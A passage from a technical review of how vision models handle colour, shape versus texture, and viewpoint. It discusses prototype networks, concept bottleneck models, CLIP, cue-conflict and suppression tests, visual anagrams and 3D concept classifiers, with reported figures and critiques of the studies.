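*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents ProtoConcepts, which leaves colour mixed with the other properties but gives the viewer more pictures to compare. Each prototype is a ball in the space of the network's activations, rather than a match to a single training patch as in ProtoPNet. The viewer sees training patches that fall inside the ball. If these are all the same blue but differ in shape, the prototype probably stands for the colour.

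Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, while outside it the score falls with distance from the centre, as usual. If a red throat and a grey one both lie within the ball, the prototype gives them the same score.

Ma and colleagues give an example of this from the ruby-throated hummingbird, in which only the male has a red throat. ProtoPNet's explanation for classifying a male was a single patch that included the red throat, which suggests that red was decisive. The patches in the ProtoConcepts prototype had red or grey on the throat but shared features such as a grey head and a white breast. The researchers concluded that this prototype represented the head and its transition to the body, and that it might not represent only a red throat.

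The training objective penalises large balls because they could include patches with nothing clear in common. But when the balls started too small, many contained no training patches and the researchers removed them. In one version with 202 initial prototypes, 61 remained with a starting radius of 4.0, and accuracy was 81.5%. With a starting radius of 4.5, 188 remained and accuracy was 85.2%.

Ma and colleagues also asked online workers to guess which of two species a network had chosen. Workers were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, the latter no better than chance. Seeing several patches evidently helps, but the patches can only show variation in the training photographs. If every patch in the ball shows a red head, the viewer can't tell whether a blue head would also fall inside the ball.

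### Birds with one attribute swapped

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures of CUB species with one attribute changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, to get colours that don't occur in nature. They used the pictures to test concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then the species.

The picture generator had a similar weakness to the models it was meant to test. When asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it tended to produce an ordinary Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues solved this by generating two pictures at the same time from the same random noise, one of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. This type of generator removes noise step by step, and at each step the researchers averaged the noise predictions for the two pictures wherever they were close. They gradually loosened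 this link so that the pictures could diverge. The second picture guided the first towards the yellow crown, and the researchers then discarded it.

For each combination of species and attribute, the researchers generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which another model, InternVL-2.5, identified the new attribute most confidently. People then checked a sample for each attribute. The final set covers 33 species and 768 combinations.

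The table shows how often several models predicted the new attribute, which was present, and the original one, which was absent. The second column is calculated from the published accuracies. A concept embedding model is a variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single yes or no.

| Who answered | Reported the new attribute | Reported the original attribute |
|---|---|---|
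| Concept bottleneck model, stages trained separately | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Concept bottleneck model, stages trained together | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. That comparison is a little unfair, because most birds lack any given attribute and a conservative model will often predict that it is absent. The two bottleneck models' errors are more informative, because these models reported the replaced attribute more often than the one in the picture. On ordinary CUB photographs, they were about 96% accurate on the same attributes. They had apparently learned which attributes go with which species, and were inferring the crown's colour from the rest of the bird.

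Training may have encouraged this, because these two models learned from labels that were the same for every photograph of a species. But versions trained on labels for individual images detected the new attribute even less often, at most 32.8% of the time. CUB's individual labels are noisy, and matched the species-level labels only 57.5% of the time in the researchers' check, so better labels might still help.

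Models that match images with text, such as CLIP, did little better. When choosing among the options for one attribute, such as crown colour, the best model was right 46.8% of the time. People scored 92.4%, and guessing would give 9.3%. The models chose the original attribute for 18% to 27% of the pictures.

People had some advantage because the researchers had removed attributes that human checkers found unclear. InternVL gave the right answer for every picture that passed its check, so at least one vision-language model can often recognise such combinations. The published results combine colour with shape and pattern, so they don't show how much of the failure involves colour.

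A "blue crown" concept that stays active when the crown turns yellow is invariant to the very property in its name.

### Units that need colour

Ordinary classifiers also contain units that depend on colour. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-M, an early CNN trained on ImageNet. They averaged the 100 image patches that activated each unit most strongly and measured how colourful the average was. Patches of different colours blended towards grey, which gave the unit a low score. By this measure, 40% of units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers. One unit in the fourth layer responded to red mushrooms.

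Like other measures based on top images, this index fails to capture how the unit responds to patches of other colours further down the ranking.

Another index compares activations directly. Let w be the unit's activation on a colour patch and w′ its activation on a greyscale copy. As *Planckian Jitter* (2022) defines it, colour selectivity is

α = 1 − Σw′ / Σw.

If a unit's activations add up to 50 on the colour patches and 30 on the copies, α is 0.4. The paper counts units above 0.25 as highly colour-selective and those below 0.1 as practically colour-blind. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) applied a similar method to CLIP. They found a slightly smaller share of colour-selective units than is usual in networks trained to recognise objects, and suggested that learning to process written text had displaced some of these units.

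Removing colour is a different test from changing it. A unit that responds to any vivid colour and a unit that responds only to red would both lose activation in greyscale. Only recolouring would show that the first unit responds regardless of which vivid colour is used.

A model may still infer colour from a greyscale picture, because it can associate the object with its usual colour. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested this with pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one typical colour. They converted the pictures to greyscale, evened out the brightness and passed them through five vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the typical colour from each model's activations, and tested it on kinds of object that it had not seen in training. At the best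 layer, it was right for 40% to 44% of objects, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of images that showed an object in its usual colour and in an unusual one. The classifier could still predict the usual colour from greyscale versions of the images, but it could not recover the unusual one. The remaining signal therefore came from the kind of object, not from traces of the original colour. A unit that stays active on a grey banana might detect shape and ignore colour, or it might represent things that are usually yellow.

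### Grey and wrongly coloured pictures

How much accuracy a classifier loses without colour depends on what it has to distinguish. In the study by Rafegas and colleagues, VGG-M's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1% on greyscale images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds or species. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used 16 broad categories and found that removing colour lowered the accuracy of three networks by an average of 4.81%. People's accuracy fell by 1.88%, which was not statistically significant, although some people coped with grey images better than others.

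The effect of a wrong colour has to be measured separately from the effect of missing colour. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) describes a design that uses three versions of each picture, in natural colours, in grey and in unnatural colours. Comparing results on the natural and grey versions shows how much the right colour helps a network, and comparing the grey and unnatural versions shows how much a wrong colour misleads it.

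*Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) compared 63 people with three networks on pictures with a primary colour laid over them. People's median accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.0%, and the networks' from 76.2% to 38.1%. The networks' drop was not statistically significant, but with only three networks, the test had almost no chance of finding a significant difference. An overlay also tints the background and can reduce contrast, so the study doesn't show what happens when only the object changes colour.

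In both comparisons, people lost less accuracy than the networks. But the networks are old, and the tasks were to name whole objects, which people can often do without colour. Neither study compared people and networks on recoloured parts.

### Colour in current vision-language models

Chen and colleagues showed greyscale pictures of objects to three vision-language models and asked what colour each object was. The correct answer was always "gray", but Molmo gave it for only 23.4% of objects, PaliGemma for 17.3% and mPLUG-Owl for 14.9%. The objects' usual colours may have influenced the answers, or the models may be generally unlikely to answer "gray".

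Arias and colleagues found that CLIP tends not to name black, white or grey as a shape's colour when another colour is present. They showed it single shapes on plain backgrounds and asked for the shape's colour. When the shape was black, white or grey and the background was coloured, CLIP chose the background's colour more than 99% of the time. When the shape was coloured and the background was black, white or grey, it chose the shape's colour 93% of the time. Changing a yellow bill to black would therefore be a particularly hard case for a concept built on CLIP.

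The object also affects which colour names a model uses. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers rendered objects such as mugs and sofas in 957 colours. Qwen2.5 used common colour names for 55% of plain colour samples and 90% of coloured objects. This is weaker evidence about the model's internal concepts, because it may have represented the exact shade in both cases and only output a simpler name for the objects.

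Written words can override colour. When Arias and colleagues showed CLIP colour names printed in a different colour on a white background, it chose the written name 81% of the time and the colour of the letters 17% of the time. They also found units that responded to a colour whether it appeared in the letters, in the background or as a written name. Such a unit for red would respond to the word "red" in blue letters, so its activation could be high when nothing in the picture was red. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP usually chose the colour of the letters when the word was meaningless. But when the researchers added the made-up word "zarp" to the possible answers, CLIP treated it as a colour too.

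More recent models can also depend on colour where it should not matter. X-rays have no natural colour, and software can display the same brightness values in grey or in various colour schemes. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) reports that vision-language models' answers about biomedical images change with the colour scheme. For one X-ray, two colour schemes led to the same answer as grey and three did not. Repeating an instruction to ignore colour had a detectable effect in only two of eight combinations of model and dataset. Both involved the same set of medical images, where the repetition slightly reduced Claude's dependence on the colour scheme and slightly increased GPT's.

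### When a head concept should ignore colour

An X-ray classifier should be completely invariant to the display colours, and a classifier of car models should be almost completely invariant to colour. Birds are harder because colour sometimes separates species and sometimes separates the sexes within a species. A classifier must accept both a red and a grey throat on a ruby-throated hummingbird, but it may need to reject a black bill on a yellow-billed cuckoo. How invariant it should be therefore differs between species and between parts of the same bird.

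The changes a concept should ignore also depend on its name. A head detector should respond to a head of any colour. A red-head detector should respond only to red heads, including one on a species whose head is normally blue. The bottleneck models failed this kind of test on SUB.

A network can have one concept for the form of a head and another for its colour, and combine them to identify the species. LucidPPN comes close to this, although each species has its own head prototype and the greyscale branch still responds to brightness. When a head has the right form but the wrong colour, its greyscale match can stay at 0.9 while the combined match falls to 0.18. A PIP-Net or ProtoPNet prototype gives only one score for form and colour together, so a drop after recolouring shows that colour matters to the prototype, but not whether the network can still find the head.

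## Shape against texture

A unit that responds to every bird's head may be detecting the texture of feathers rather than the shape of the head, since feathers look different from fur or bare skin even in a greyscale photograph. Most experiments on this question test whether whole classifiers label objects by shape or by texture. The answer depends partly on the test and partly on whether "shape" means short stretches of outline or the arrangement of the whole object.

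### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tests two explanations of how CNNs recognise objects. A common view was that they combine edges into parts and parts into objects. The other possibility was that they mainly recognise textures, such as fur. An ordinary photograph of a cat can't separate the two because it shows both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so the researchers made images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

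The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, each set divided equally among 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. The texture for an animal was typically a patch of skin or fur that filled the frame, while the texture for a bottle was a picture of many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that all four networks in their main test classified correctly.

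Style transfer combined a photograph of a cat with a picture of elephant skin to produce a cat covered in elephant skin. The method adjusts an image's pixels step by step to meet two conditions. The image's activations in a CNN must resemble those of the cat photograph at each location, which preserves the cat's shape. The correlations between the CNN's channels, taken over the whole image, must resemble those of the elephant skin. These correlations record which features occur together but not where, so they capture texture.

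Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. Their analysis excluded the 80 images in which the two categories were the same. Ten people saw each image briefly and then clicked on one of 16 category icons.

The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue. If n_s answers name the shape's category and n_t name the texture's, then, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes it,

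shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Suppose a network names the shape in 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture in 600 and something else in 400. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the 400 other answers don't count. Suppose training then weakens its response to texture, so that it names the texture in only 100 images but still names the shape in 200. Its shape bias rises to 200/300, or 67%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

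People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

The instructions to these ten people didn't mention shape or texture. When the researchers told another group to ignore shape and choose by texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias. Adults apparently find it hard to ignore shape, which fits children's preference for shape when they learn names.

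The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested BagNets, CNNs that can only use small windows of the image. A BagNet with windows of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of repainted images when it was trained and tested on those. Small patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, so a network trained on it can do well without learning whole shapes.

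### Scores since 2018

Greater size and newer designs alone have not closed the gap between networks and humans. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4, whatever their architecture, training objective or amount of data. The paper also tested a ResNet-50, an architecture from 2015, with training that imitated the development of human vision. It outscored all the standard CNNs, vision transformers, networks trained without labels and large vision-language models in the comparison, some of them much larger. Its score came close to the human range, which the paper starts at 0.88, the average for four- to six-year-olds.

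Other changes to training shift networks towards shape. In a seven-category test in *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), networks trained on line drawings and then on colour photographs chose shape more often than networks trained only on photographs. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of an image classifier. Its standard classifiers still mostly chose texture on conflict images made from a smaller version of ImageNet.

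### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict images push networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence from across the image receives more evidence for the texture's class. The textures also carry colour and fragments of outline, so an answer that matches the "texture" may depend on those instead. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to look for matching shapes. The group that tried to choose by texture used the same icons, so its results don't rule out this last effect.

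Good evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background of cue-conflict images and left it on the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks without any retraining. The increase was about as large as that from training on repainted images. Geirhos and colleagues had already found a weaker texture bias in CNNs when they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white.

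Burgert and colleagues also argue that, even with perfect images, the test would show which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture conflict. This may differ from how much the network's accuracy depends on each cue in ordinary photographs. They therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

They disrupted shape by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the whole object but leaves large pieces intact, while a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also cuts through the object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 images in 16 categories, and the people chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a percentage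 of accuracy on the unaltered images.

| Who classified | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
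| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy after smoothing but just over a quarter after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

These figures do not fully support the paper's title. The shuffle and the filter were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information in the image, while a nearly identical version of the filter left 52% of the texture. The two measures are not on a common scale, but the filter clearly left a lot of texture for a network to use. Smoothing also reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than the 3 by 3 shuffle did. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' original hypothesis that texture matters more to CNNs than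 *global* shape.

The advantage of modern training is also uncertain. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some training recipes already include image alterations similar to theirs, such as blanking out squares, so some networks may have been trained to handle broken-up pictures.

### How one network can get two verdicts

The two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same network even if both work perfectly. A network might score each class by adding 3 points for the right texture and 2 for the right outline, then choose the class with the most points. It would label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", by 3 points to 2. It would also choose the texture's class for every other pairing, so its shape bias would be 0%.

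If we remove the skin texture from an ordinary photograph of an elephant, the outline gives "elephant" 2 points and no other class has any, so the network still answers correctly and its accuracy does not fall. The network therefore looks completely dependent on texture in the conflict test and independent of it in the suppression test. It actually uses both cues, gives more weight to texture, and can classify correctly with either one alone.

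Suppressing a cue is closer to ordinary use than combining cues that don't occur together in real objects, such as a cat's shape and an elephant's skin. But suppression can miss a cue that the network regularly uses if another cue can replace it. So if accuracy drops only slightly when texture is suppressed, the network can recognise objects without texture but may still use it when it is available.

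Two papers from 2026 accept some of this criticism and continue to measure preference. *The Shape of Events* trained a classifier to imitate a model of event data, which emphasise edges, and the classifier's results on the cue-conflict test came close to people's. The paper describes this as a shift in preference towards shape, not strictly as less reliance on texture. It also shuffled squares of the images and found that the new classifier lost accuracy faster than the original, so here both kinds of test pointed towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows cue-conflict images that separate shape and texture poorly, and proposes a new benchmark to replace them.

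Which features a network relies on also depends on what it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial pictures, where a class may be a field or a housing estate. Smoothing the texture reduced their performance far more than it did for networks that classify everyday photographs. Networks for medical images depended more on colour.

### Local outline and overall arrangement

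A camel's silhouette has local features, such as the curve of the hump, and an overall arrangement, with the hump above the legs and the neck at one end. A network could recognise the curve without representing the arrangement. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested the two separately with six black silhouettes, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. VGG-19's top five predictions included the correct class for all six.

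The researchers first rearranged the pieces of each silhouette, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. VGG-19 still ranked the right class in its top five for five of the six silhouettes. Ten people, who saw each picture for one second, named only 23% of the rearranged objects. The researchers then restored the overall shape and gave the outline sawtooth edges. VGG-19 failed on all six, while another ten people named 92%.

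This reversal is striking, but six silhouettes are very few, and rearranging their pieces did affect the network. On average, the right class was 2.26 times as probable before the pieces were moved. Besides removing local curves, the jagged edges may have looked like fur, since several of VGG-19's wrong guesses were curly-haired dogs. The results show that VGG-19 made little use of global shape when naming these silhouettes, but some inner layer could still represent it, so they do not establish Baker and colleagues' conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape.

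Shape also mattered more for man-made objects than for animals. Baker and colleagues filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the texture of a different object and compared the probabilities that VGG-19 gave to the two classes. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. They suggest that tools and instruments have distinctive local curves, while many animals differ mainly in their proportions. If so, texture may be especially important for recognising birds.

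VGG-19's top prediction, though, matched the shape for five of the 40 images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, therefore overstates this result when it says that the networks classified such images by texture.

VGG-19's use of shape depended on colour even in plain silhouettes, which have no texture. The right class was among its top five guesses for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only 9 when they were red and 7 when they were white on black. Its top five guesses for a red cannon included "fire engine".

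### The same pieces as a wolf and an elephant

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that a model can pass only by using the arrangement of an object's pieces. Each visual anagram in the test has 16 square pieces that show one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. They made the pictures with an image generator that works by removing noise, like the one used for SUB. At every step, the generator estimated the noise for a wolf in the first order and for an elephant in the second. Combining the two estimates gradually produced pieces that suited both animals.

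They made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σ 1[first picture right and second picture right],

where N is the number of pairs. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures. It could be right about half of all the pictures and still score zero. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

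Scores for the 86 networks ranged from almost zero to near the human level. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on class labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same type trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%. The best of these models do have access to global shape, contrary to the claim that trained networks do not, though that claim may have been roughly right for VGG-19.

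Networks do not seem able to solve anagrams using only the joins between neighbouring pieces. BagNets, which can process small areas around the joins but not the whole arrangement, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%.

Shape bias predicted these scores poorly. The correlation was 0.64, so shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in the scores. Three methods raised shape bias a lot but hardly changed the configural score: training on repainted images, training against adversarial noise, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their activations. These methods probably reduce the network's reliance on texture without improving its ability to recognise how parts are arranged, as with the change from 25% to 67% in the earlier example. Some sparse autoencoders also keep only the most active units, so this result is a reason not to assume that sparse concepts represent whole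 shapes better.

The anagrams are limited to generated paintings of nine animals, and Doshi and colleagues point out that the images test whole objects, not how a network represents individual parts. The researchers also had to obtain answers from models in different ways, for example by comparing SigLIP's image features with written category names but using trained classifiers for most other models. This could explain some of the differences between models, though probably not a gap of 54 points.

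### How much each cue can do alone

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, used separate networks for shape, texture and colour. The shape network received a map of the object's outline and estimated depth. The texture network received four greyscale patches from inside the object. The colour network received an image with the same mix of colours but a scrambled spatial pattern. A final network combined the three.

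The researchers put together three sets of ImageNet classes, one that they expected people and networks to tell apart mainly by shape, one by texture and one by colour. They then showed 109 people images reduced to a single cue. Each cell in the table gives people's accuracy, then the single-cue network's, in per cent.

| Set of classes | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
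| Differing mainly in shape (12) | 90 / 90 | 49 / 84 | 17 / 71 |
| Differing mainly in texture (14) | 33 / 64 | 40 / 81 | 11 / 65 |
| Differing mainly in colour (17) | 32 / 70 | 20 / 73 | 47 / 82 |

People and the networks did best with the same cue in each row. Ge and colleagues describe their performance as quite similar, but the accuracies are not. For the classes that differ mainly in shape, people did poorly with colour alone, while the colour network was right 71% of the time. A likely reason is that the networks had trained on hundreds of reduced images per class, while people saw only two ordinary examples of each. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much class information each cue contains than of how people normally use it.

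Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each cue contributed to the combined network's decisions. They multiplied each of a cue's features by how strongly the predicted probability responded to small changes in that feature, then added up the results. Colour contributed most on CUB. They consider this reasonable because birds have similar shapes and all have feathers.

Three differences between the studies could explain why this seems to contradict the result from LucidPPN, whose greyscale branch alone was almost as accurate on CUB as both branches together. Ge and colleagues' "colour" includes the amounts of black, white and grey, which a greyscale image keeps. Their shape and texture networks also had no information about where a bird's markings were, while LucidPPN's greyscale branch did. Finally, as with cue conflict and suppression, the studies ran different tests. Ge and colleagues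 measured how much colour contributes when the other cues are present, and the LucidPPN comparison measured accuracy without colour, so colour can contribute the most in the first test and still be almost dispensable in the second.

### From the whole classifier to its head concept

Shape bias describes a classifier's final answers, which depend on many concepts. Suppose a classifier's "bird" score gets 6 points from units that respond to the outline of a bird's body and 2 from a "head" unit that responds to feathers. In a picture of a bird's shape with elephant skin, the head unit stops responding, but the outline units still add 6 points. If the skin adds only 4 points to the "elephant" score, the classifier answers "bird". A classifier that did this for every such image would have a shape bias of 100%, even though its head concept depends entirely on texture.

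Doshi and colleagues estimated how much each pixel contributed to the decisions of a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images. The most influential areas were often small, texture-rich fragments rather than the whole object, even though this kind of training raises shape bias.

InceptionV1 has curve detectors that respond to a curve whatever its texture, but a classifier with such units could still rely more on texture than on shape when it labels an image. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the deeper layers of CNNs contained shape information that the networks did not consistently use for classification.

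Researchers have to measure a concept's own activation to learn about that concept. Nauta and colleagues did this for ProtoPNet's prototypes, but their shape test used a wavy distortion that bends the outline without changing the order of the bill, eye and crown. A prototype whose activation did not depend on this order could therefore still get a high score for shape.

A fuller test would measure a head concept's activation on at least four pictures: an ordinary head, the same head with fur in place of feathers, a patch of feathers with no head, and a head with its parts rearranged. If the activations were 10, 3, 9 and 9, the concept would be a feather detector. If they were 10, 9, 1 and 2, it would respond to the arrangement of a head's parts, whatever their texture. If they were 10, 9, 1 and 9, it would respond to local features, such as the curve of the bill, wherever they appeared. The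 same pictures would work for a channel, a prototype or an autoencoder unit. The new texture should cover only the head, because an activation can also depend on the background.

The result probably depends on which layer is tested. Doshi and colleagues compared a network's representations of whole pictures at each layer, using pairs that either were made from the same pieces or showed the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, pictures made from the same pieces were more alike, even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. In the later layers, two wolves made from different pieces were more alike, and by the end, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces were more alike in every layer.

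The researchers also restricted which patches could exchange information inside DINOv2. When they limited each patch to its nearest neighbours at one of the middle layers, the configural score fell sharply. When they blocked the nearest neighbours and allowed only more distant patches, the score hardly changed. DINOv2's middle layers therefore seem to compute how parts are arranged by combining information from distant areas of the picture.

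These measurements cover whole layers, so they do not show what any one unit does. But they suggest that a late unit in such a network could respond to a wolf's ear but not to the same pixels when they are part of an elephant. An early unit would probably respond to both.

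## Viewpoint and pose

Recolouring a bird's head in a photograph leaves its outline, bill and eye where they were. When the bird turns its head, the outline changes, the eye may disappear and the bill may hide part of the face. A concept cannot respond to parts that are not visible in the image, so a test of viewpoint also needs a rule for how the concept should respond when part of the object is hidden.

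A change of "pose" can mean that the whole object turns relative to the camera, or that its parts move relative to one another, as when a bird spreads its wings. Most experiments test only the first, usually with rigid objects such as cars and chairs, because a computer can easily draw these from any side.

### What a turn does to the picture

A flat patch of surface looks narrower as it turns away from the camera. If it is w pixels wide when it faces a distant camera, then after a turn of θ degrees its width is

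w cos θ.

A patch that is 40 pixels wide when it faces the viewer narrows to about 35 pixels after a 30-degree turn and 20 pixels after a 60-degree turn, and it disappears at 90 degrees. Small turns therefore change the image little, but larger ones compress the pattern that a filter has learned to detect and eventually remove it from view. Turning also reveals surfaces that were hidden.

Changing the viewpoint also changes an object's outline. From the side, a bird's bill sticks out against the background, but from the front it lies in the middle of the face. A unit that detects the bill by its outline has little to respond to in the front view, even though the bill is fully visible.

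A network can discard hue with a fixed formula, as LucidPPN's greyscale branch does, but no such formula exists for viewpoint because two views of an object show different surfaces. The network has to learn which views belong together. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, point out that CNNs have no built-in mechanism for handling rotation in depth and can become tolerant to it only through training.

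A drop in activation can be correct when an object turns. If a bird turns its back and a concept's activation falls from 10 to 0, that is right for an eye detector, because the eyes are now hidden, but wrong for a head detector, because the back of the head is still part of the head.

### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

A network can recognise an object from different views by detecting each view separately and then combining the results. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that seem to do this for dogs' heads. The network had to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and it developed many units for dogs.

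Olah and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights that connect these units across four layers. When an earlier unit is active, a positive weight raises the activation of the later unit and a negative weight lowers it. Over three of the layers, the network has two mirrored sets of units, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the units for one direction inhibit those for the other. Both sets then excite later units that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

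A simplified version shows what the inhibition contributes. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place in the image. The two pathways and the final head unit compute

left = max(0, l − r), right = max(0, r − l), head = left + right.

A left-facing head might give l = 9 and r = 1, so the head unit's activation is 8. The mirror image gives the same result. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout might fit both patterns moderately well, with l = r = 6, giving an activation of 0. A unit that simply added l and r would give 10 for either head and 12 for the jumble. The real circuit is less tidy, but the inhibition should similarly help separate a head from a jumble of its parts. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, because a unit that responded to the parts in any order would also have responded to heads facing either way.

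The weights also depend on position. Some units detect a head with a neck and respond to the head only on the side where it should be. In the final step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the later unit over areas that extend in different directions from the centre, so that the snouts can meet at the same point.

This is good evidence that the two pathways exist, since the weights are part of the network's computation. Two other observations support the interpretation of the final unit. Photographs that activate it show dogs' heads, and an image optimised to activate it shows a head with a geometry no real dog could have.

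It is less certain how much the final unit depends on the two pathways, because Olah and colleagues also mention more direct routes by which features such as eyes and fur influence the later head units. Editing the weights would be a stronger test. If the account is right, cutting the left-facing pathway should weaken the response to left-facing heads much more than to right-facing ones. Olah and colleagues left this test for a later article, but they had rebuilt the curve detectors with weights set by hand, and the copies behaved much like the originals.

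Left and right views are also easy to combine, because a dog's head is nearly symmetrical and its two profiles are almost mirror images. The back of the head shows different features and would need its own detectors. The circuit therefore explains tolerance of left and right views better than tolerance of pose in general, although Olah and colleagues describe the final unit as pose-invariant. They suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, which would show where the unit's response begins to fall.

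Combining views in this way resembles view-based theories of human recognition more than geon theory. A single part prototype cannot combine views, because it compares the image with only one template. Any tolerance it has to changes in viewpoint must come from the layers below, which would have to represent the two profiles similarly.

### Concepts fixed to a surface

Another approach is to give the network information about the object's three-dimensional shape during training. The classifier CAVE (Concept Aware Volumes for Explanations) is trained this way. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that needs less information about pose.

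CAVE starts from an existing classifier, NOVUM, which represents each class as a simple solid with about 1,130 points on its surface. Each point has a fixed position on the solid and its own list of numbers. During training, the program uses the object's pose to calculate which points face the camera and where they should appear in the photograph, then trains the activations at those places to match the points' lists. Training also makes each point's list differ from those of distant points on the same object, other classes and the background. A point near the front of a car should therefore match the front of a car in every photograph that shows it.

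More than a thousand points per class are too many for a person to inspect, so CAVE groups points with similar lists and uses the average of each group as a concept. The usual number is 20 concepts per class. If f_i is the list of activations at place i in a new image, and h_y^(j) is concept j of class y, the class score is

s_y = Σ_i max_j f_i · h_y^(j).

The sum covers the places whose best match belongs to class y. All the vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity.

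The classifier does not need to be given the pose of a new object. Its last step adds up the contributions of the matched concepts, regardless of how they are arranged. A car's wheels could in principle contribute just as much if they were on its roof, unless the earlier layers responded differently to wheels in that position.

The 2025 version uses cuboids and recorded poses. The 2026 version uses ellipsoids and trains on poses estimated by another model, Orient-Anything, because few datasets include recorded poses.

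### Measuring overlap on a mesh

Pham and colleagues also proposed 3D Consistency (3D-C), which measures whether a concept stays on the same surface in different photographs. It doesn't need part labels, but it does need a mesh for each object class, which is a computer model made of small triangles.

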